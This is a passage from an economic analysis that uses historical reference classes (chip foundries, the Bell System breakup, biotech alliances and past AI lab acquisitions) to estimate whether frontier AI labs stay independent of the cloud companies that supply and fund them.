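|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 27 |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 14 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 10 |
| Below 10 nm, at commercial scale | Count for 2023 | 3 |

The three survivors are TSMC, Samsung and Intel. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* uses a different count, which falls from 25 companies in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16. The fourth was GlobalFoundries, which stopped developing its 7 nm process in August 2018, as *Communications of the ACM* reported.

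*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* also explains the fall with some simple arithmetic:

1. The fixed cost of staying at the frontier, including the cost of developing the process, rose by about 13% a year.
2. The chip market grew by about 5% a year, so a manufacturer whose market share stayed the same fell further behind its costs every year.
3. If 25 equal manufacturers become four, the average share rises from 4% to 25%, or about 14% a year over the period.
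4. Market growth of 5% and share growth of 14% together exceed 13%, so the survivors can pay.

Each manufacturer that left therefore made the race more affordable for the others. In practice, market shares were not equal, and Intel was already too dominant to grow this way. Its fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to over 100% in a decade. The article calculated that, on these trends, only one manufacturer could survive by some point between 2026 and 2032, and concluded that the industry would have to slow down instead. Three companies were still mass-producing advanced chips in April 2024, though American Affairs ranked Intel a distant third.

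The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), which campaigns against monopolies, disputes that scale caused the concentration. It blames business practices, and argues that memory chips need similar investment but have intense competition. Memory is a weak counterexample, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply almost all DRAM, the main type. The rising cost of fabs seems to explain concentration in manufacturing better.

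### Why the renters did better than the owners

Jerry Sanders, a co-founder of the chipmaker AMD, told an industry forum in 1991 that "real men have fabs". In 2009 AMD spun off its factories into GlobalFoundries, and a state-owned investment company in Abu Dhabi later took full ownership of them. Yeung and colleagues credit the spin-off with saving AMD from near-bankruptcy. When GlobalFoundries gave up on the 7 nm manufacturing process, AMD could have TSMC make its newest chips. If AMD had still owned the factories, it would have had to pay to develop the process itself or fall behind.

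Owning chip plants could be very costly. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), IBM lost $700 million on its two main plants in 2013 and 2014, then paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them.

Fabless chip designers meanwhile grew quickly. They earned $16.7 billion in 2000, or 7.6% of the world's chip revenue. Their revenue had reached about $50 billion by 2007 (Computer History Museum, *An Evening with Morris Chang*), and in 2020 it was $153 billion, about a third of the total.

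Rising capital costs pushed companies out of chip manufacturing and gave the remaining manufacturers a reason to serve as many designers as possible. Under the absorption view, by contrast, such costs are a reason for specialists to sell themselves to the companies that own the plants. TSMC has spent 30% to 50% of its revenue on plant and equipment in most years since 2009, and it needs many customers to keep that equipment busy. Cloud companies have a similar reason to want several labs as customers, but unlike TSMC, they can also use their machines for their own models.

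### How many designers stayed independent

Nobody seems to have followed all 250 early start-ups, so a count has to use a smaller group. One possible group is the six designers named by Yeung and colleagues or by Wong and Plummer that had no fab and were not part of a larger company in 2000.

| Designer | Independent in 2010? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Still independent |
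| Qualcomm | Yes | Still independent |
| MediaTek | Yes | Still independent |
| Broadcom | Yes | Avago, another chip company, bought it in 2015 |
| Altera | Yes | Intel bought it in 2015 |
| Xilinx | Yes | AMD bought it in 2022 |

All six companies stayed independent for at least ten years, and three were still independent after 22. Altera was the only one bought by a company with leading-edge fabs. The buyer, Intel, was already making some of Altera's chips, so this is the only case in the group of a supplier buying its customer.

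The six-out-of-six result is inflated because the sources mostly name designers that became large. The rule leaves out Cyrix, a fabless microprocessor company founded in 1988 and sold in 1997 to National Semiconductor, which had its own fabs. It also leaves out hundreds of now-obscure firms. The American Economic Liberties Project calculates that mergers within the industry have cut the number of independent American chip companies by more than 40% since 2010. So design stayed independent of manufacturing, but individual designers were still at risk of being bought.

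Regulators helped keep one important supplier neutral. Arm, a British company, licenses ready-made circuit designs to much of the industry and had about 40% of that market in 2020. Nvidia agreed to buy it that year, which would have made many of Nvidia's rivals dependent on Nvidia. The FTC sued to stop the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up in February 2022, before any court ruled. AMD completed its purchase of Xilinx that same month. The Xilinx deal seems to have gone through because Xilinx was one designer among many, whereas nearly the whole industry needed Arm's designs.

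The main difference from AI is that TSMC has no products of its own to favour, whereas the big cloud companies have their own models. The cloud companies look more like the integrated chipmakers that rented out spare capacity in 1985.

The finances also differ a lot. A fabless company typically pays its foundry 40% to 45% of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in 2025 came to about 130% of its revenue, so it needed investors' money to pay its main supplier. A chip designer can also do well without the newest manufacturing technology, whereas an AI lab that stays a generation behind is no longer a frontier lab. Less than 5% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2019 was for generations below 10 nm, and cars, cameras and many other products use older chips.

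### Splitting up the Bell System

Until 1984 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most US telephone service through a group of companies known as the Bell System. AT&T owned the long-distance network, the local lines into most homes and the factories that made the equipment. To settle an antitrust case, it gave up the local lines on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies, known as the Baby Bells, took them over.

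AT&T kept the long-distance business, where it competed with MCI. Long-distance calls still began and ended on local lines, so both companies paid the Bells for access. AT&T and MCI correspond to the labs, and the Bells to the cloud companies.

The 1984 settlement also kept the Bells out of the general long-distance market. Under this court order, the owners of the expensive local networks could not compete with the long-distance carriers that depended on them. TSMC later adopted a similar restriction voluntarily by not competing with its customers. AT&T and MCI both survived the following decade.

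Congress replaced this arrangement with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Bells could enter the long-distance market once they had opened their local networks to competitors. They had to connect calls with those competitors, sell them services at wholesale prices and rent them parts of the network at regulated rates. The Act ended the rule that had kept AT&T and MCI's suppliers out of their business, but it also gave the two companies a right to use those suppliers' local networks.

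### The companies that rented lines

Investors rushed to fund the new local companies, known as competitive local exchange carriers. Their number rose from 94 in 1996 to 355 in 1998, according to federal figures cited at a U.S. Senate hearing. Some resold the Bells' service under their own names, and others built networks.

Lehman (2003), in *CLEC*, counted about 300 competitive local carriers in 1999, with a combined market value of $87 billion. By 2002 there were 200, worth $4 billion in total. At least ten went bankrupt in 2001, some very large, according to Institutional Investor's *a necessary evil* (2002). eWeek's *Competitive Carriers* (2001) observed that the local market was returning to its original shape.

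People disagreed about the cause. The Washington Post (2000) reported that many of the new companies suspected the Bells of deliberately delaying when a customer wanted to leave. The Bells had a motive, because a company renting a line from a Bell was usually taking that Bell's customer. Lawsuits over the Act also slowed competition.

Around 2001, the economists Crandall and Sidak concluded that anticompetitive behaviour had nothing to do with the recent CLEC failures. They opposed proposals to make each Bell split its wholesale network and retail business into separate subsidiaries, which would have made the network side more like TSMC. Techdirt's *CLECs* (2003) also reported the view that ordinary competition and bad decisions had killed most of the companies.

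Institutional Investor's explanation, that many of the companies renting from the Bells had operational problems, too much debt or too many competitors, fits the timing best. Share prices were collapsing across the telecommunications industry, including at companies that rented nothing from a Bell. But supplier delays do the most damage to a company that has to make debt payments every month, so both explanations could be true. The most similar risk for an AI lab is a fall in investor confidence while its suppliers are also slow to deliver.

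### When the access rules went away

The access rules were still in force during the failures of 2001, and they mattered more to the companies that survived. The rules let a company rent every part of the network it needed from a Bell, including the switches that route calls, and sell local service without building anything. AT&T and MCI did this to sign up households across the country, and Techdirt reported in January 2003 that the remaining small companies expected to do well with the same kind of access.

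Companies that leased lines from the Bells had little protection if price regulation ended. Suppose a company charges a household $45 a month, pays the Bell a regulated $25 for the line and switching, and spends $15 on billing and marketing, which leaves it $5. If regulation ends and the Bell raises its charge to $32, the company loses $2 a month on every household, even if nothing else changes. The Bell can then win those households back while still charging $45.

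The sequence of events in 2004 and 2005 was close to this:

1. In March 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the main rules that let competitors rent the whole set of parts.
2. That summer the government chose not to appeal, and AT&T stopped looking for new household customers.
3. Early in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, ended the Bells' duty to rent out switches for these customers and allowed a year for the transition.
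4. SBC, one of the Bells, agreed to buy AT&T in January 2005, and Verizon, another Bell, agreed to buy MCI in February.

SBC completed its purchase of AT&T in November 2005 and took the AT&T name. Verizon completed its purchase of MCI in January 2006. Both buyers owned local lines that their targets had been renting.

The sales had other causes besides the loss of access. Long-distance calls were getting cheaper every year, and people were moving to mobile phones. MCI had also been through an accounting scandal and bankruptcy under its previous owner, WorldCom, and the Bells had won permission to sell long-distance service throughout their territories by the end of 2003. AT&T and MCI would probably have sold themselves eventually, but the end of the access rules removed their best alternative, selling local and long-distance service together as the Bells could.

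A stand-alone AI lab has no regulated price, but its supply contracts give it similar protection until they expire. If Anthropic still depends heavily on Google and Amazon when its contracts with them run out in the 2030s, it will have to negotiate new terms without a regulator's support.

### Two counts for telephone companies

The telephone count changes completely with the starting date. The first two rows below cover national long-distance companies that depended on the Bells for local lines. This excludes Sprint, the third big long-distance company, because it had its own local networks. A company passes if no local carrier bought it within ten years of the starting date.

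| Group | Starting date | Lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T and MCI | January 1984 | 2 of 2 |
| AT&T and MCI | February 1996 | 0 of 2 |
| New local companies | 1999 | At most 200 of about 300, and probably far fewer |

AT&T and MCI each sold themselves less than three months before the ten-year mark from 1996. Starting a few months earlier would have counted both as survivors, so neither 0% nor 100% is a sensible estimate by itself. Comparing the two periods is more useful. Both companies survived for a decade while the owners of the lines could not compete with them, and both sold themselves within a decade after that changed in 1996. Under a stricter rule, MCI would count as failing in 1998, when WorldCom bought it.

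The figure for new local companies is an upper limit, because if 200 companies existed in 2002, at most 200 of the 1999 group had survived three years. Total market value had also fallen by 95%, which suggests that most of the survivors were in poor shape. Crandall and Sidak acknowledged, though, that the new companies as a group had taken considerable market share from the Bells by then. Customers can benefit from an industry of independent companies even when most of them fail.

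The telephone case differs from AI mainly because a local line was close to a monopoly. A company that disliked the Bell in Chicago could not rent the same household's line from the Bell in New York, and laying a second wire to every house cost too much. A lab can move its work to another cloud company. Akimitsu's concentration scores, which add up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, give a rough measure of this difference. Akimitsu gives cloud computing a score of 1,410, about what seven equal companies would have. A household served by one local network was at or near 10,000, the score for a monopoly.

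The new telephone companies also mostly sold the same service as their suppliers at a lower price, so a Bell company lost little by driving out a reseller. A cloud company that drove out Anthropic would lose the customers who want Claude.

### How long a neutral supplier takes to appear

Labs would be in a much better position if they could rent computing power from a large company that had no models of its own. Chip designers, unlike telephone companies, got a large supplier that didn't compete with them. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are the closest equivalent in AI.

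TSMC's history suggests that such a supplier can take a long time to catch up. In 2000, 13 years after its founding, TSMC had $5.1 billion of revenue, but its technology still trailed that of the leading integrated chipmakers. In 2015 it was still slightly behind Intel. Its 7 nm process went into production in early 2018, 31 years after its founding, when Intel was struggling with its own next generation. A neocloud that took as long to match Google's data centres would do so well after this forecast ends in 2036.

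Neoclouds should move faster because they can buy finished chips from Nvidia instead of inventing a manufacturing process. But those chips come from the same few factories that supply everyone else. CNAS (2026), an American think tank on security policy, reported in May that companies planning new data centres consistently named chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck, and TSMC's chief executive said the same about his own company's output. Later in the supply chain, Akimitsu gives the advanced packaging that joins AI chips to their memory a concentration score of 8,100, because a single company does nearly 90% of it.

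TSMC promises not to compete with its customers, but it still has to choose which to serve first when it can't serve them all. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI chips as well as buying them, and they can order in quantities that few neoclouds could finance. A shortage therefore gives them an advantage over neutral cloud companies, even though TSMC is neutral. If chips become plentiful, a neutral cloud company is much more likely to grow large enough to supply a frontier lab.

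## What happened to cloud customers, biotech firms and earlier AI labs

Chip designers and telephone companies depended on their suppliers, but those suppliers didn't usually own shares in them. Closer comparisons include companies that run on a rival's cloud, firms in technology alliances, and earlier AI labs. Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class, and the share of those cases with a given outcome the base rate. The base rate depends heavily on which cases are included, so each count below begins with its rule for inclusion.

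### Renting a cloud from a competitor

A cloud customer counts here if it reached $1 billion in yearly revenue and ran most of its product on a hyperscaler's cloud while that hyperscaler sold a similar product. Many companies qualify, and the table lists five of the best known.

| Company | Competing product from its host | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Amazon's Prime Video | Stayed with Amazon |
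| Snowflake | Data warehouses from Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Stayed with all three |
| MongoDB | Databases from the same three | Stayed with all three |
| Databricks | Data analysis tools from the same three | Stayed with all three |
| Dropbox | Amazon's file storage | Moved most of its files to its own data centres by 2016 |

None of the five customers was bought by its host. One left, and the other four stayed and grew on their hosts' machines despite competing with them. *Amazon’s ‘flywheel’ created a $2.4 trillion company* (Del Rey, 2025) described Netflix as one of Amazon's biggest streaming rivals, on a day when record subscriber growth had just added more than $40 billion to Netflix's market value. Snowflake signed a new $6 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud division in 2026.

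The count of zero out of five overstates the case for independence, because a list of large independent companies leaves out any that a cloud provider bought early. Google agreed in 2025 to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a fast-growing cloud security firm that such a list would not include.

These companies also owe their hosts far less than the labs do. In January 2026, Snowflake owed about $2.7 billion in minimum payments, mostly to cloud providers, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its accounts. Its product revenue was $1.33 billion in the following quarter, so about six months of sales would cover that. Anthropic's $276.2 billion in minimum payments to three clouds equals about four years of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Even if Snowflake's new $6 billion commitment were all additional, its total would be less than two years of product revenue.

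Databricks looks the most like Anthropic, since Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all invested in it. But Databricks doesn't need a new generation of scarce chips every year to keep its customers. The cloud count is decent evidence that a hyperscaler will tolerate a large, profitable rival as a customer, but it provides little evidence about a customer that also needs the hyperscaler's money.

### From alliance to takeover

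Hagedoorn and Sadowski (1995), in *Exploring the potential transition from strategic technology partnering to mergers and acquisitions*, tested whether companies use alliances as a first step towards buying their partners. They counted as alliances only agreements in which separate firms, neither with a majority stake in the other, shared technology or did research together. They excluded joint ventures that only made or marketed a product.

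They matched two databases:

1. One held nearly 13,000 technology agreements from 1970 to 1993, and the other about 125,000 mergers and acquisitions from 1980 to 1994.
2. After aligning the industries, they had 6,060 alliances, about 16,400 mergers and acquisitions, and roughly 1,900 parent companies.
3. They looked for cases where the same two partners merged, or one bought the other, between one and ten years after the alliance began.

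Of the 6,060 alliances, 143 (about 2.4%) led to a merger or acquisition between the partners, 64% of them within five years. Only about 16% of the 143, or roughly 23, involved a large company buying a smaller partner. The published version of the study, *The transition from strategic technology alliances to mergers and acquisitions* (1999), kept the conclusion that this transition "hardly ever takes place".

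That rate is too low for the labs. About three-quarters of technology alliances in those years were contracts with no shared equity, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in labs. A company can also have many alliances but be bought only once, so for a lab with several cloud partners, the relevant figure is the chance that any of them buys it. The study's percentages allow some rough adjustments.

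| Way of counting | Takeover rate |
|---|---|
| All alliances | 2.4% |
| Partners in the same industry | About 3.1% |
| Alliances in new fields such as information technology and biotechnology | About 2.0% |
| Alliances with shared equity, if all 143 takeovers came from these | At most about 9.4% |
| Companies instead of alliances | At most about 7.5% |

The data also ended in 1994, so an alliance signed in 1993 had only a year to become a takeover. The study could not detect cases where an outsider bought one of the partners.

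Joint ventures end in acquisition much more often than alliances do. Hagedoorn and Sadowski cite an earlier study by Kogut in which about a quarter of nearly 150 American joint ventures ended in an acquisition, and a 1982 study in which one of the parents bought more than half. But a joint venture's parents created it and already control it between them. Anthropic has its own founders, board and public shareholders, so its rate should be closer to that of alliances. For an ordinary company whose partner holds a minority stake, a 5% to 10% chance of acquisition over a decade seems fair, before allowing for how much money the labs need.

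### Signing a deal when money is short

Small biotechnology firms need years of funding before they have a drug to sell, and they often get it from a large drug company. Their contract has to settle who controls the research, the manufacturing and the marketing. Merges and Lerner (2000) examined 200 such contracts in *The Control of Strategic Alliances* and found that the smaller firm kept more control rights when it had more money of its own.

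In *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003) studied 200 agreements that biotech firms signed between 1980 and 1995. They compared agreements from periods when the industry could easily raise money by selling shares with agreements from periods when it couldn't. When money was harder to raise, small firms relied more on alliances with large corporations to pay for research.

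The theory behind the study, by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, starts from the same idea as Grossman and Hart's. The small firm should sometimes hold the control rights because its effort matters most, but it can't insist on them if the large partner is its only source of money. Lerner and Tsai reported results consistent with this theory in an earlier version of the study, *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (2000). Agreements that were signed when financing was scarce and gave most of the control to the large partner were significantly less successful than the others, and disproportionately likely to be renegotiated once the market improved.

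Some of the difference in success may come from the firms rather than the terms, since a firm that has to sign in a bad year may have had weaker projects to begin with. Weaker projects don't explain the renegotiation result as easily.

OpenAI followed this pattern when it loosened its exclusive deal with Microsoft after finding other investors. The biotech evidence suggests that the reverse can also happen. If OpenAI's current funding round goes badly, the first sign of lost independence would probably be a new contract that gives a supplier more control, well before any takeover bid. The voting test would usually miss such a contract.

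### Roche and Genentech

Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, sold a majority stake at a low point. In 1990, its new heart drug was selling less well than expected, and its share price had fallen to around $20. Roche, a Swiss drug company, bought 60% of Genentech in a $2.1 billion deal and gained an option to buy the rest until June 1995, according to Pink Sheet's *A Brief History of the Roche/Genentech Partnership*.

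Roche held most of Genentech's shares but took only two of its 13 board seats (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Roche also agreed not to raise its stake above 75% unless it bought the whole company at once. Genentech would still have failed the voting test in 1990 because of Roche's majority, but for years it ran much of its business as a separate company.

| Date | What Roche did | Roche's stake afterwards |
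|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Bought a majority | 60% |
| 1995 | Extended its option by four years instead of using it | About 66% |
| June 1999 | Exercised the option, for $4.2 billion | 100% |
| July 1999 to March 2000 | Sold shares back to the public in three offerings | A majority |
| March 2009 | Agreed to buy the rest again, for $46.8 billion | 100% |

By 1995 few people expected Roche to use its option to buy the rest of Genentech, which would have cost more than $3 billion at $60 a share. BioWorld reported that Genentech negotiated the option's extension partly to protect its share price. When Roche did buy the rest in 1999, it let Genentech operate independently and planned to sell up to 19% of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roche Will Buy Rest of Genentech Shares* (1999).

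Roche's last purchase of Genentech shares was hostile at first. According to Genentech's *Not Business as Usual*, the company's head of corporate relations heard about the bid from a newspaper reporter in July 2008, hours before the offer reached the chief executive. Genentech's board rejected it. Steve Krognes, a former Roche executive, later told an audience at Knowledge at Wharton that once Roche had announced it wanted the whole company, "there was no way back", because a failed bid would have poisoned the partnership. Roche owned 55.7% of Genentech before the offer and 93.2% after shareholders had tendered their shares, according to Medical Device Daily (2009).

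The price matters most for AI. In 1999 Roche paid $4.2 billion for about a third of Genentech, at a price the two companies had fixed in 1995. In 2009 it had no fixed price and paid $46.8 billion for about 44%. An option with a fixed price lets a shareholder wait without paying more if the company succeeds. No cloud company has such an option for control of Anthropic or OpenAI, so one that waits to see whether a lab succeeds may have to pay far more, as Roche did in 2009.

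Genentech is a single famous case, and Roche started with a majority stake, which no cloud company has in either lab. Still, it suggests that a large owner can leave a research company alone for a long time and then take full ownership. Roche did this twice, after about nine years each time.

### Eleven AI labs

The AI labs considered here are companies that started after 2009 in North America or Europe, began outside any larger company, and set out to develop general-purpose AI. No register of such labs exists, so the table lists eleven of the best known. It leaves out labs that started after 2023, which have had little time to fail, and smaller firms such as Reka AI.

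| Lab | Founded | What happened by December 2026 | Absorbed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Google bought it in 2014 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | The OpenAI Foundation controls it | No |
| Cohere | 2019 | Agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha and keep its own name | No |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | Agreed to become part of Cohere | Pending |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Listed its shares in November 2026 | No |
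| Character.AI | 2021 | Google licensed its technology and hired its founders in 2024 | By licence-and-hire |
| MosaicML | 2021 | Databricks bought it in 2023 | Yes |
| Inflection | 2022 | Microsoft licensed its technology and hired most of its staff in 2024 | By licence-and-hire |
| Adept | 2022 | Amazon licensed its technology and hired its leaders in 2024 | By licence-and-hire |
| xAI | 2023 | SpaceX bought it in February 2026 | Yes |
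| Mistral | 2023 | Raised €3 billion in September 2026 | No |

Other companies took voting control of three of the eleven, or 27%. Counting the licence-and-hire deals as absorption doubles that to six, or 55%.

If only hyperscalers count as buyers, Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind is the only full takeover among the eleven labs, or 9%. Google, Microsoft and Amazon made all three licence-and-hire deals, and including those brings the total to four labs, or 36%. Since the DeepMind purchase, hyperscalers have absorbed these labs only through such deals.

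| Rule for counting | Absorbed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another company took voting control | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| The same, leaving out xAI | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Voting control or licence-and-hire | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| The same, if the Aleph Alpha merger closes | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| Voting control or licence-and-hire, by a hyperscaler | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Only labs with over $1 billion a year from AI by 2025 | 0 of 2 | 0% |

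Adding Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, three Chinese labs that no larger company controls, would cut the share that lost voting control to 21% and the share under the wider count to 43%.

The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha is a sale between two small labs. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, put Cohere's 2025 revenue at $240 million. Cohere said in September that regulators still had to approve the deal. Aleph Alpha had already moved from frontier models to software that helps customers use AI, without having been bought, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026).

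The merged company will have a smaller version of the labs' usual arrangement, in which an investor also supplies computing power. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, is investing €500 million (about $573 million) and will provide computing from its own cloud business. At a valuation of $20 billion, that money would buy about 3% of the company, on top of whatever Schwarz receives for its existing Aleph Alpha shares.

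### How SpaceX came to own xAI

xAI is the hardest of the eleven to classify because Elon Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX when they merged. xAI had bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX paid entirely in shares. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders would have received about a fifth of the combined company.

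The reasons for the merger fit the absorption view closely. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a lab with billions of dollars in debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, brought in nearly 70% of the group's revenue. Four months after the merger, SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion in all. xAI probably could not have raised that much by itself.

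But the merger left Musk in control, and no rival bid tested the price. He still expected to hold about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after its listing. The case is good evidence that a lab with heavy losses may need a richer parent, but not that the parent will be a hyperscaler, since SpaceX isn't one. The 20% row in the table fits the view that Musk was rearranging his own companies.

xAI may soon be part of something larger still. SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, were discussing a merger in October, according to Rao and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*. By late November directors were negotiating the terms, and Parekh estimated that the combined company would be worth more than $3 trillion, with Musk holding about 74% of the votes if his special shares carried over.

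### Revenue and age

Only OpenAI and Anthropic meet the table's revenue rule, and no company has absorbed either. Including X's advertising revenue would probably put xAI over $1 billion too, which would make the count one absorbed lab out of three.

The revenue rule covers OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs the forecast is about, but it also determines much of the result by excluding labs that were bought or lost their founders early. Google bought DeepMind before DeepMind had a significant product, and the founders of Inflection and Adept left after about two years, so none of the three labs had time to reach $1 billion. The count of zero out of two is therefore weak evidence that revenue protects a lab, though large sales did help Anthropic raise money from the public.

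The labs have been independent for a combined 49 years, counting each from its founding to the year it was absorbed, or to 2026 if it hasn't been. Three takeovers in 49 years is about 6% a year, and including the three licence-and-hire deals raises that to about 12%. These are annual hazards, meaning the chance that a still-independent lab is absorbed in a given year. The rate has not been steady, because all three licence-and-hire deals happened within about six months in 2024.

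All six absorptions came within about four years of the lab's founding. OpenAI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic have together spent about 14 years past that age without being absorbed. If the 12% annual hazard applied at every age, the chance of this would be roughly one in six, which is weak evidence that older labs are less likely to be absorbed. If regulators approve Aleph Alpha's merger, it will be the first of the eleven labs to be absorbed after its fourth year.

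## Whether a lab can pay for frontier training on its own

xAI joined SpaceX with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell far more than xAI did, but their compute bills are also much larger and have been multiplying by three or four every year. If revenue can't keep up, they will have to raise more money each year, and few investors other than their own suppliers can provide it on that scale.

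### One training run and the whole bill

Published figures for the cost of training a model usually cover only the final run, which produces the finished model. The usual method spreads the price of the chips over their working life and counts only the share for the time the run takes. If a lab uses $4 billion of chips for three months and the chips last four years, the run costs one-sixteenth of the price, or $250 million, plus electricity.

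*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used this method to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. It found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* follows Epoch AI's database to July 2026 and estimates that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

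Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year. The compute in the largest runs grows fivefold a year while each dollar buys 49% more computing power, so the cost grows about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49). But a tenfold rise in a little over three years is only about twofold a year. Labs now publish little about their biggest models, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025, so the 3.5 figure relies heavily on older models.

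The final run is a small part of what a lab pays, so the gap matters less than it seems. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute that year, so even a $400 million run would have been 2.5% of its bill. A lab that could afford only the final run would have no money for the experiments needed to learn how to train the model, or for the chips to serve it.

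Anthropic's total compute spending is also growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 58% of its revenue for the quarter, up from 48% the quarter before, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

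| What is growing | Multiple per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5 (about 6 in 2023) |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7 |
| Computing power per dollar of chips | 1.49 |
| Hyperscalers' cash from operations | 1.23 |

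The growth in the hyperscalers' spending (1.7x) and the improvement in chips (1.49x) multiply to about 2.5x, which is roughly the growth in chips sold. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute bills are growing faster than the hyperscalers' spending, so the two labs are taking a rising share of the world's compute.

### What the labs and the clouds can spend

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. It lost money on its operations in the later quarter, but its margin was 15% excluding stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

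The listing added about $117 billion after fees, according to Zinner, for a total of roughly $264 billion. Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of the new money.

OpenAI has less room to pay for frontier training on its own. In October it expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to 虎嗅网, but was still at about $50 billion at the end of November. Annualised revenue is a projection from recent sales, which OpenAI calculates from active subscriptions and forecast customer usage (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Its advertising revenue grew from $2 billion to $3 billion a year, but that is only about 6% of the total.

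OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is about equal to OpenAI's current annualised revenue, while Anthropic's compute spending is 58% of its annualised revenue. Anthropic's figure would be about 63% if its revenue, like OpenAI's, excluded the roughly 16% that marketplaces keep.

The hyperscalers have far more money than either lab, but they are spending it faster than they earn it. Wall Street's consensus forecast for their 2026 capital spending on AI rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI projected that the five largest companies' capital spending would exceed their cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that this had already happened in the second quarter.

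According to Epoch AI's trend lines, Oracle had already crossed that point by June and Amazon was crossing it. On the same trends, Alphabet, Google's parent, would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder.

Google now raises money from outside investors too, which weakens the absorption view's assumption that integrated labs fund themselves from the profits of older businesses. But Google is still very profitable. If Google and OpenAI both stopped building data centres, Google would still earn cash from advertising, while OpenAI would lose its place at the frontier and still have large bills to pay.

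### Borrowing on a supplier's credit

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. No stand-alone lab could have paid for several of these out of savings before 2026. Labs rent the capacity, and others borrow the money to build it.

The seller often helps, which is called supplier finance. It can lend to its customer, buy the customer's shares, or promise lenders that it will cover part of their loss if the customer stops paying. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal of the last kind, which paid for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for Anthropic:

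1. Anthropic agreed to lease the equipment for five years.
2. A company that exists only for this deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors, in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, to buy it.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers what investors are still owed on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit of $29 billion.

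The largest group of investors with Broadcom's protection lent $24 billion at 5.75%, while investors without it lent $4.5 billion at 8.5%. If the protection explains the whole gap of 2.75 percentage points, it saves $660 million a year on the $24 billion. The true saving is smaller, because the protected investors are also repaid first.

A supplier can take risks that a bank would refuse. Suppose a chip company sells a lab $10 billion of equipment that cost $6 billion to make. A bank that finances the purchase puts up $10 billion, so it needs to be nearly certain of repayment. If the chip company finances it instead, it puts up only equipment that cost it $6 billion, so it breaks even, ignoring interest, with a 60% chance of full repayment.

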